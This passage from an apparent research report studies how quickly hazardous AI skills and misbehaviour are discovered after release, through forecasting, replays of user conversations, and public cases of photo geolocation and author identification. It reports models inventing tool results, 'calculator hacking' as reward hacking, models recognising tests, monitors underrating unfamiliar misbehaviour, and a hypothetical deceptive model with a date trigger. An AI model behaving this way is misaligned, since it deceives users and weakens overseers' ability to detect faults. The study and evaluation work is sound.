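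Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Using prompts that the collection marks as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 evaluation prompts, the forecasts for all eleven models were too low for at least some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, and forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models. The test was hard because 44 prompts is less than half the smallest set that Jones and colleagues used. For most of the other WildChat measures, such as the length of replies, forecasts were too high on average, so a developer cannot make the forecast safe by adding a fixed margin.

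A developer also can't easily check whether the straight-line assumption holds. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) studied the distribution of the most toxic outputs of four open models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to change the shape of the tail considerably, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 30 times smaller. Zhou calculates that detecting a meaningful difference in shape takes at least 1,570 extreme observations from each model, whereas the forecasts here use ten. However, after a suitable change of scale, Zhou found tails fairly close to the exponential shape that Jones and colleagues assume.

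Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that straight-line fits can also mislead when predicting how often a model will succeed at a task, such as a mathematics problem, if it can try thousands of times. One trend may dominate the first few attempts and a slower one the later attempts, so a line fitted to a small sample can follow the wrong trend. They got better predictions by estimating how the difficulty of the tasks varies and giving the hardest ones a larger share of the attempts. Their method covers mathematics and programming as well as attacks on safeguards, so it could help forecast when a known but unreliable skill will start to appear.

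Other researchers have tried to estimate elicitation probabilities with less computation. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) found that in small models, searching for inputs that lead to a rare output gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal values, and that both methods beat plain sampling. Angell and colleagues instead make a deliberately unsafe version of the model, collect its answers and weight each one by how likely the original model was to give it. They matched the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but their method requires access to the model's parameters.

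With these better measurements, Angell and colleagues also accurately forecast worst-case risk on queries outside their evaluation set. However, they had produced 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and split the rewordings at random between the evaluation set and a simulated deployment only a little over twice as large. Almost every request in the deployment therefore had another version in the evaluation set. Real users' requests would seldom be so similar to the testers' requests.

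### More queries of the same kind

The exploration gap is the difference in number and variety between the uses that testers try before release and those that users try afterwards. Jones and colleagues isolated the effect of number by drawing the evaluation and deployment queries for each substance from the same source, so the deployments were larger but no more varied. They found that more queries alone are enough to expose failures that a small test misses, and that testers can often predict these failures to within a factor of ten.

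Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts only up to 90,000 queries for worst-case risk and 500,000 for aggregate risk. They expect the trend to hold in real deployments, but forecasting from 1,000 queries to the 100 million a model might receive on a busy day means extrapolating across five powers of ten. Their longest tests covered about three, and they report that the forecasts tended to drift upwards the further they extrapolated.

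Forecasting is harder when the queries in deployment are more varied than those in the evaluation set. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum instructed a model to keep a password secret, then tried to extract it with various kinds of prompt. When the evaluation set contained only the mildest kind and the deployment contained the others, the squared error of the forecast rose more than fourfold. They also prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their most extreme cases. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording, such as different users might produce, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several powers of ten.

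Attackers also adapt to a model's refusals, and the model's circumstances can change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No sample of earlier conversations, however large, would show a pattern that predicts this change.

For unknown skills, the main obstacle is that testers have to name a behaviour before they can measure its elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues needed a target sentence and a key word for every substance, and even a more flexible judge of harmful answers needs a definition of harm. The method can therefore improve only the testing of skills already on a developer's list. In the trial with sampled answers, harmful answers were rare because Claude 3.5 Haiku had been trained to refuse. That trial forecast how often a safeguard would fail, which is only indirect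 evidence about how long users take to find a new skill.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release, so that a developer could track the highest elicitation probability so far and estimate how much longer the risk will stay low. They also suggest drawing test queries from earlier use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) applies that idea by replaying past conversations through an unreleased model.

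## Replaying and reading real user conversations

A company that already runs a chatbot can use people's conversations with its previous model as a large supply of realistic test queries. OpenAI replays such conversations through a new model before release and counts how often the new answers are bad, a method it calls deployment simulation. It has also searched users' messages after release for signs that an answer went wrong. Both methods can find problems that nobody thought to test for, but these are mostly problems of behaviour, and either method could miss a hazardous skill.

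### How a replay works

Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, they keep the conversation only up to and including that message and have the unreleased model write the next answer. An automated audit then searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the researchers' list.

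The researchers add any new kinds of behaviour to the list, finalise the instructions that a grading model will use to recognise each one, and count how often each occurs. They use the share of answers that show a behaviour as their forecast of how common it will be after release. After release, they grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast. Most safety tests can't be checked like this. A score of 94% on deliberately difficult requests helps to compare two models, but it gives little idea of how often users will meet the failure.

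The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. More than half were with GPT-5.4. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine involve dishonesty, such as inventing web search results.

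### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's older test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real requests that made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the 20 categories. Within those nine, there were 13 cases where a category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases (92%), and the older test did so in seven (54%).

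The gap is partly due to extremism, which accounts for three of the older test's six misses. Every model had a perfect score on that test's extremism questions, so it could not detect any change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the older test in seven. When small changes are also included, the simulation got the direction right in 20 of 27 cases and the older test in 16.

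The simulation also produced 60 forecasts, across three releases, of how often particular kinds of misbehaviour would occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. A high correlation is to be expected, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model, and any sensible forecast will reflect that. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that the rates had not changed since GPT-5.2.

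Williams and colleagues had registered a prediction that the simulation would do better than that simple assumption, and the results did not support it. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and in only three of the nine where the rate had changed less. A developer doesn't know before a release which categories will change.

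The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
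| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple, which nobody could have predicted from the old rate. But it also predicted a steep fall in the browser trick, which instead became three times as common, at 21 times the predicted rate.

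To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. A perfect replay would have reproduced the real rates, so any difference had to come from the replay software or the simulated tools. These were the main source of the largest errors. Changes in what users asked for mattered much less, and with a perfect replay the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since changed the software. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported that replaying GPT-5.5's conversations through GPT-5.5 gave a median error of a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar faults.

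The team filed two sets of forecasts for GPT-5.4. It filed the first before release and the second, made with improved software, while people were already using the model but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The first set did not beat the older test by a statistically significant margin (*p* = 0.13). In the final comparison, the simulation's advantage was narrowly significant (*p* = 0.047), but only after the team had corrected errors that it discovered once the results were known. These corrections made the comparison harder for the simulation, and Williams and colleagues still decline to treat the result as confirmation. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. OpenAI published estimates for GPT-5.5 before release, but it changed its software so much afterwards that it could not check them fairly.

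### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking, and it was the only significant new misbehaviour that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT conversations over the whole period. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score highly in training without doing what its trainers wanted. The sums may have been harmless, but a user could wrongly believe that an answer rested on a web search.

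When the researchers later replayed GPT-5's conversations through GPT-5.1, the automated audit detected calculator hacking. If OpenAI had run this audit before release, it would have known about the behaviour before the public encountered it. The case also shows that old conversations can reveal new problems, since the behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1 and ordinary requests that users had made to GPT-5 were enough to elicit it. For misbehaviour that occurs in everyday use without special prompting, a replay could in principle reduce the discovery lag to zero.

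This is only one case, and it was an easy one, because calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour studied in GPT-5.1 and the researchers already knew about it when they tested whether the audit would find it. Audits of real GPT-5.4 conversations and simulated GPT-5.6 conversations found nothing new, and calculator hacking did not appear at all in the GPT-5.6 simulations. These results are reassuring only to the extent that the audits would have detected a new misaligned behaviour if there had been one.

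The audit could have missed calculator hacking if the behaviour had first arisen in GPT-5.4. At the simulated rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, a replay of 200,000 would contain only three or four examples. In planning their audit, Williams and colleagues assumed that it would reliably detect a new kind of behaviour that appeared at least ten times. Users would in that case have encountered calculator hacking 21 times as often as the replay suggested.

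An automated judge may also detect an unfamiliar problem but underrate it. OpenAI tested this in April 2026 with the software that monitors its staff's use of coding agents. The researchers took cases of serious misbehaviour, removed all or nearly all mention of the relevant category from the monitor's instructions, and ran the monitor on them again. It still gave 95% of the cases at least a moderate rating, but it rated fewer than half as serious. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated serious, so most of the test cases would probably not have reached a reviewer. OpenAI said it was adding steps to pick out unusual cases from those with lower ratings.

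### Models that recognise tests

Replays have another advantage: they look like real use. Williams and colleagues collected answers by GPT-5.2 from real conversations, replays and conventional tests, and asked separate copies of the model whether each example came from a test. The copies identified 98.9% to 100% of the examples in every group of conventional tests. The format of these tests made them easy to recognise, for example because they used exam-style questions or an instruction to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". The copies also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays as tests, often because a user was trying out the model or had asked for help with schoolwork.

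A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently during one, so the researchers also looked at the reasoning that GPT-5.2 writes before it answers. In tests of deceptive or otherwise misaligned behaviour, this reasoning explicitly mentioned an evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. In most cases the reasoning contained no mention of a test, even when the model could easily have recognised one. Recognising tests cannot explain why Challenging Prompts gave poorer forecasts, because its requests come from real conversations and it was not part of this comparison.

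Models may recognise replays of more complicated work more easily. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the company replayed about 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure for the original work was 0.76%, but OpenAI warns that it is hard to compare because several different models did that work. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The gap was about as wide when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning had shown such awareness, so that awareness probably doesn't fully explain Astra's better record.

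Astra's suspicions may not have come from flaws in the replay. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a reader asked what makes a model wonder whether it is being evaluated. One reply named tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last looked at it, and said that these have the same effect in real use.

### Rare events and new abilities

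A replay can only show what happens in the conversations it includes. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including one.

Even much more common events can escape an audit. The researchers calculated that, with a sample of 700,000, their audit could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 answers. At that rate the sample would contain 20 examples on average, and very probably at least the ten that the audit was assumed to need. OpenAI puts the limit for measuring the rate of a behaviour at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A developer could study rarer behaviours by choosing conversations that are more likely to go wrong and correcting for that choice afterwards, or by extrapolating from small samples, as Jones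 and colleagues do.

New abilities are a harder problem than rare events because replaying more old conversations may not reveal them. People adapt their requests to what a model can do. Someone who has learned that a chatbot can't plan long laboratory work will stop asking it to, so the conversations replayed with the next model will contain few such requests. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their results across the GPT-5 series are not evidence that the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden jump in what models can do.

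The study also left out the uses in which a new skill is most likely to appear. It excluded conversations with file attachments, business customers' ChatGPT accounts, the coding agent Codex, and the interface through which outside programmers connect OpenAI's models to their own software. These programmers are the people who build scaffolds. Because the new model writes only one answer in each replayed conversation, a skill that emerges over a long exchange would be hard to see. Simulating several exchanges did not noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments, but those estimates were of misbehaviour, much of which is visible in a single answer.

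Replaying work that involves tools poses another difficulty, because an unreleased model that sent real emails or deleted real files could cause the harm the test was meant to forecast. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses. In an experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, a judge compared each simulated continuation with the real one and tried to identify the real one. The judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, when the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a store of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

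These simulations have had some success in predicting misbehaviour. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take serious unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.5 when OpenAI staff used it for coding, and monitoring of their actual use showed an increase of similar size. The simulations would be less informative about an unknown hacking skill, because the simulated result of a new kind of attack on a network would be a guess.

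### Learning from users' reactions

Users' replies to a released model contain information that no test has. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to use it. Language models acting as judges read past ChatGPT conversations, again only from users whose settings allow it, and look for those in which the user's mood gets worse. Without a list of faults to look for, the judges assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, quote their evidence, and group similar cases together.

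Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its centre was. ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake, then repeatedly insisted that there had been none in the user's area. In another, a user made an ambiguous request for a small program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, and the user ran it and lost all their data. The judge could identify this mistake because the user came back and described what had happened. A grader that saw only ChatGPT's answer might well have found nothing wrong.

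To check the method, Sheahan had the judges compare successive models without telling them what differences to expect. They found that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements, and that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. These findings matched what users and OpenAI's own tests had already shown. On a separate set of conversations with known faults, newer judges found more of the real problems for a given number of false alarms and rated their severity more accurately. The oldest judge, o1, was only about a year old but was not good enough for the job, so this kind of search has only recently become practical. It should improve as models do.

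Worsening mood helps identify violations, but checking only the conversations where it occurs could miss most of them. If 5% of conversations turned sour, for instance, and these were twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they would account for just under 10% of all violations, and the judges would never see the rest. Sheahan does not report how long problems had existed before the judges found them, so the work shows that such a search is possible but not how much sooner it finds problems.

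### Why skills are harder to see than misbehaviour

The example most relevant to hazardous skills is a probable scam. A user asked ChatGPT to rewrite messages pleading with another person for a gift card, and ChatGPT produced a polished version, although it had earlier advised against asking for money. The judge examined the conversation because it misclassified the distress in the pleas as the user's own unhappiness. Sheahan calls the discovery "a fortunate catch". Calmer messages would have shown no sign of trouble, and a user who gets the dangerous help they wanted would probably be pleased.

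Replays can also miss hazardous skills, because their audits look for misbehaviour. Inventing a search result is clearly misbehaviour, but an expert answer to a question about a virus may be accurate, polite and within the rules. Such an answer contains nothing for the audit to flag, even if no earlier model could have written it. OpenAI says the study looked only for new kinds of misaligned behaviour, though a replay could in principle measure any property of a model's answers.

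A developer could adapt the method to look for skills. A replay gives the old and new models' answers to the same request, so a judge could pick out cases where the new model succeeded at something the old one had failed at. This would raise the share of a skill's appearances that someone notices, which, as the earlier calculations showed, can shorten the lag as much as adding users. But the judge would need enough expertise to tell a correct answer from one that is only plausible, and the skill would still have to come up in the replayed conversations. The method would be most useful for skills that ordinary users come across by accident and don't recognise.

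With both methods, the developer also learns of a problem before anyone else. If OpenAI finds one in a replay or in users' private conversations, the public learns of it only when the company discloses it. So even if the company finds a problem quickly, the public may not discover it for a long time. The company can still act on what it knows, including during a limited release.

### Public conversations as a substitute

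Few organisations can do any of this, because it requires many recent conversations and permission to use them. Outsiders can use WildChat, which has a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through three of the GPT-5 models. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

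*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the work to five OpenAI models. By the rule of three, a behaviour must occur in about 3 in 100,000 answers to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations. Calculator hacking was common enough to appear, and GPT-5.1 showed it at about the same rate when answering the WildChat messages as in real use, although people had written those messages at least 18 months before the model came out. An outside group with access to GPT-5.1 could have found the problem without OpenAI's private data.

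However, errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most related to tools and long tasks than for the rest. Calculator hacking is one of the six, so its close match was not typical. WildChat consists mostly of brief chats. About two-thirds contain no more than two user messages, and 3% of the sample contained only a greeting. Outsiders also cannot usually read a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error for dishonesty and similar faults rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error in measuring how often a model hides its uncertainty roughly tripled.

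WildChat makes it possible to compare models from different companies, which cannot show each other their users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat messages, then had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, Anthropic's tool for placing models in invented scenarios that tempt them into serious misconduct. The two methods ranked these eleven models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Everyday chats may therefore reveal something about how a model would behave when much more is at stake. But Sheahan and Carroll think it equally possible that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty. In that case, the match would not be evidence that WildChat can expose rare and serious failures.

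An outside group can replay WildChat before a release only if the developer gives it access to the model. After release, anyone who can pay for 100,000 answers could do it within days, which might reveal common misbehaviour to the public much faster than waiting for users to complain. Replaying would be less likely to reveal new skills, because people wrote these messages for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had little reason to ask for things that only a much later model could do.

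## Skills that users reported within days of a release

Users try things with a new model that nobody tried with older ones, and they sometimes report a worrying skill within days. In April 2025, users of OpenAI's o3 found that it could work out where a photograph was taken. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named the authors of unpublished texts. Both discoveries came soon after the model's release, but older models could already do some of the same things. Counting from the release of those older models gives a lag of months, possibly more than a year.

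### Locating photographs with o3

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. Both could crop, rotate and zoom in on a picture while reasoning about it. By 17 April, people were posting photographs on the social network X with o3's guesses at where they were taken. Many treated this as a game of GeoGuessr, in which players guess a place from Google Street View images. Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos* suggests that an example in OpenAI's own announcement started the trend. BGR (2025) reported that afternoon that the trend was going viral and called it unsettling. On 18 April, PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) presented the ability as something users had just discovered.

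Warnings came almost as quickly. TechSpot (2025) pointed to doxxing, or publishing private information such as where someone lives, since even a selfie with little in the background might reveal a location. On 26 April, Willison (2025), in *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, described a test that anyone with a $20-a-month subscription could repeat. Willison also quoted Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat, whose investigators often locate photographs. Higgins compared the change to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one, because the job is the same but faster. The model is a convenience for trained investigators, but the skill counts as hazardous because it removes a real obstacle for stalkers, who may have neither the training nor the patience to do the job by hand.

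The ability to locate photographs was not new, however. TechCrunch also gave its test photographs to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024 without o3's ability to reason about images. According to TechSpot, GPT-4o gave the same answer as o3 more often than not, and did so faster. In one case o3 was clearly better, correctly placing a purple rhino head in a bar in Williamsburg, New York, while GPT-4o guessed a pub in the UK. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* (2025) also relays TechCrunch's finding and concludes that the ability already existed but public awareness of it had grown.

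### What OpenAI had already published

OpenAI had known since at least 2023 that its models could work out where a photo was taken. It finished training GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, in 2022 and began giving outsiders early access in March 2023. More than a thousand testers tried it over three months. In a sample of their requests from July and August, a fifth asked for general explanations or descriptions of an image, including where it was taken. OpenAI also measured how well the model could name the city shown in photos from public collections.

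OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (25 September 2023) warned that the model's ability to work out where a photo was taken could reveal the location of people who wanted to keep it private. It described the danger as limited because the model usually got no closer than the right city. The warning appeared in a technical safety report and drew far less attention than o3 did 19 months later.

A large trial with ordinary users did not bring the skill to public notice either. By September 2023, 16,000 blind and partially sighted people were testing GPT-4V through an app called Be My AI and asking for an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. OpenAI's summary of their feedback covers errors, such as describing a menu item that did not exist, and their wish for descriptions of people's faces, but it does not mention guessing locations. The testers mostly asked about things in front of them and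 usually knew where they were.

More than 100 outside testers examined GPT-4o from March to June 2024, and geolocation was one of their topics. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives no result for it. In a footnote, OpenAI says it found no risks from text and images beyond those in the earlier reports on GPT-4 and GPT-4V. OpenAI's safety report on o3 (2025) covers a related danger, identifying people from their pictures. The model passed all the ordinary tests for this and 95% of the adversarial ones, of which an older model, o1, passed 77%. The report has no results on working out where photographs were taken, so a reader would not have learned from it that the skill existed, though OpenAI may have tested for it without publishing anything.

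TechSpot reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said visual reasoning would make the company's tools more useful for accessibility, research and emergency response. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had trained its models to refuse requests for private information and had built safeguards to stop them identifying private individuals in images. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI also promised to act when it saw abuse. These safeguards mostly concern who is in a picture, but a photograph of the view from someone's window may reveal an address without showing any people.

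Testers had already found and documented the skill and judged it to be mild. The public took no notice until a more capable model let people treat it as a game.

### How much better o3 was

Measurements suggest that o3 was not far better than its predecessors at locating photographs, so the users of April 2025 had not found a new skill. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models on four sets of photographs. On the set chosen to resemble social media posts, GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, came within a kilometre of the right place 60% of the time, compared with 57% for GPT-4o and 37% for o3.

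This comparison is unfair to o3, which failed to give a usable answer for about 33% of photographs on average across the four sets, compared with 11% for GPT-4o. If those averages also hold for the social media set and the researchers counted failures as misses, o3 still trailed GPT-4o on the photographs each model answered, with about 55% right compared with 64%. o3 did best on the easier task of naming the city, averaging 41% across all four sets, compared with 38% for GPT-4o and 35% for GPT-4 Turbo.

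Bellingcat found a much larger improvement. In 2023 it tested the chatbots Bing and Bard and found that Bing could not locate images on its own, a finding republished by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. In June 2025 Bellingcat ran 500 tests with 25 of its staff's holiday photographs. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* (2025) notes that o3 and two versions of o4-mini beat Google Lens, a standard tool for finding where a picture comes from. Most of the other models did worse than Lens, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*.

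The choice of photographs may explain the difference. About 85% of the social media pictures that Grainge and colleagues used contain some text, so an older model may need little more than the ability to read signs. Bellingcat's photographs came from every continent and included remote countryside with no signs or roads, where examining small details at length should help more. If so, GPT-4o already had the skill for easy pictures, and o3 and o4-mini extended it to harder ones. Neither group tested this explanation.

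When Bellingcat repeated its test two months later, it found OpenAI's newer GPT-5 considerably worse than the best version of o4-mini. GPT-5 chose the wrong country in one case where the older model had named the correct street. Someone who tested GPT-5 first might have concluded that OpenAI's models were not very good at this skill.

Researchers had also warned about this skill before o3 came out. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, February 2025) tested general-purpose models on Street View images and found that many had a median error of less than 300 kilometres. An error of that size will not lead a stalker to a house, but the paper called the models powerful geolocation tools and warned of the consequences for privacy. It appeared two months before the public heard of the skill.

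Tests of o3 came soon after the craze. By 28 April, 12 days after the release, Willison had linked to a contest in which the model narrowly beat Sam Patterson, a highly ranked GeoGuessr player, over five rounds. Patterson's guess was better in three rounds, but o3 won the other two by enough to win overall. By June, *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) had cited a study of 50 private selfies from the internet, in which o3 was much more accurate than people without special training. Measured confirmation usually comes last, but for this skill it took no more than about ten weeks.

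### Naming authors with Claude Opus 4.7

The journalist Kelsey Piper runs a set of tests whenever Google, OpenAI or Anthropic releases a model. In one, she gives the model a passage from her unpublished drafts and asks who wrote it. In mid-April 2026 she tried this on Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released. She described the results in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument, 2026).

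| Unpublished text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of a political column, 125 words | Piper | Someone else | Someone else |
| School progress report | Piper | Someone else | Someone else |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Someone else |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Piper | Someone else | Not given |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | Not given |

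The column is the least surprising of the five, since Piper has published a lot of political writing. But she had never published a film review, and she considers her college essay much worse written than her current work. That essay mentions her experience in competitive debate, which she had written about publicly, so the model could have used that as a clue. ChatGPT also gave two correct answers, so Opus 4.7 was not the only model with some of this skill.

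To rule out the possibility that Claude was using her account information, Piper switched off the memory feature and used a private session. A friend got the same result for the column on another computer, and Piper got it again through the API, which bypasses the chat website. She also tested passages by friends who publish little or nothing under their own names, and Claude could not name them. But when she gave it a friend's messages from a private chat group, it guessed two other members of that group, one of whom was Piper. A stranger could still use a wrong answer like this to narrow the search to the writer's circle.

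In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) describes testing Opus 4.7 on 17 April with a new text about a martial art, a subject on which Stevens had published almost nothing. The model reliably named Stevens as the author. Stevens posted the result on 18 April and credited Piper with noticing the skill first, so Piper must have made her discovery public by then. SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026) brought it to general readers on 23 April. By 29 April, FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) had reported a second test by a well-known journalist, Megan McArdle of The Washington Post. Claude needed 1,132 words of a chapter from her unpublished science fiction novel to identify her, and fewer words of a eulogy she had written for her mother.

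### Replications and failures

Other people's results were mixed. In the online discussion of *Claude knows who you are*, one user reported no correct answers in four attempts, two of them with the older Opus 4.6. Another reported four successes and four failures, and thought the successes depended more on the text's subject than on its style. A third reported one success and said Claude declined to guess for the second text. Stevens's own success rate fell from at least 90% on 18 April to about 15% the next day, with what seemed to be the same method, and Stevens could not explain why.

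Some of the successes may be less impressive than they look, because the model may have had information about the user. Users discovered that their standing instructions to Claude carried over into private sessions, and one found that the model had received the user's approximate location. Willison had a similar problem with o3, which drew on earlier conversations until he switched off ChatGPT's memory. Such information can also cause failures. A reader of The Argument at first got wrong names for Piper's text, then noticed that most of them came from a list of favourite writers in the reader's own settings. Without the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

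The model may also be guessing who is likely to ask. Another reader suggested that Claude names Piper because she is known for testing AI models this way. People who test a model with their own writing tend to be public writers interested in AI, which leaves far fewer likely authors. Opus 4.7 identified the Finnish writer Kaj Sotala, who had heard from another Finn in the same online community that Claude kept attributing that person's texts to him. This explanation works less well for Stevens, a self-described minor internet personality writing about an unfamiliar subject. Even a success rate of 15% is far above chance when the model could have named any of thousands of people.

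Claude's explanations for its answers do not establish whether it identified a writer by style or by subject. Piper found many of the explanations absurd and suspects that the model makes them up afterwards. But the distinction hardly matters to someone who has been identified despite writing under a false name.

One participant in the discussion objected that a thousand people might try the test every week, ten might succeed, and only those ten would tell anyone. That is a good reason not to infer a success rate from the published cases. But a model is very unlikely to name one particular obscure writer repeatedly by luck, so a few well-controlled cases are enough to show that it can identify some authors. Finding out how many would require collecting texts from dozens of writers, fixing the method in advance and publishing every result, which is roughly what the participant proposed.

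### Which release starts the clock

Several users say that earlier versions of Claude could already identify them. Sotala recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.6 (users' informal name for a model from October 2024) once did something similar, though only after much more discussion and several hints. Another writer, who has published a great deal online, reports that Claude models have been able to do it since Opus 4.5, from November 2025. But another user recalls trying the experiment without success around the time of Opus 4.1, and Opus 4.6 attributed Piper's film review to someone else only days before Opus 4.7 got it right.

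These reports need not contradict each other. A model can name only people whose writing is in its training data, which contains far more writing by some people than by others. The first model able to recognise a famous blogger may therefore be older than the first able to recognise Stevens, so the blogger and Stevens would calculate different lags.

| Model that starts the clock | Public discovery | Lag | Evidence that the model had the skill |
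|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 16 April 2025 | 17 April 2025 | 1 day | Many users' posts, later tests |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 17 April 2025 | About 11 months | TechCrunch's comparison, measured tests |
| GPT-4V, September 2023 | 17 April 2025 | Almost 19 months | OpenAI's tests, mostly at the level of cities |
| Claude Opus 4.7, mid-April 2026 | By 23 April 2026 | About a week at most | Piper's tests, several replications |
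| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | By 23 April 2026 | About 5 months | One user's statement |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6, October 2024 | By 23 April 2026 | About 18 months | One user's recollection, with hints |

The figures for o3 and Opus 4.7 are lower limits, because an older model may have had the skill first. For photographs, the best-supported estimate is 11 months, counting from GPT-4o, which located some pictures precisely enough to be useful to a stalker in direct comparisons with o3. GPT-4 Turbo's results suggest that the true lag is somewhat longer. Counting from GPT-4V makes sense only if naming the right city is itself hazardous, which it might be for someone in hiding but probably isn't for most people.

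The longer figures for authorship rest on much weaker evidence. Nobody in these accounts ran a fixed set of texts through a series of older Claude models, as TechCrunch did with its photographs and GPT-4o. Anyone who still has access to those models could easily run such a test. It could show whether the skill first appeared in Opus 4.7, in which case the public found it within about a week, or whether users had overlooked it for a year and a half.

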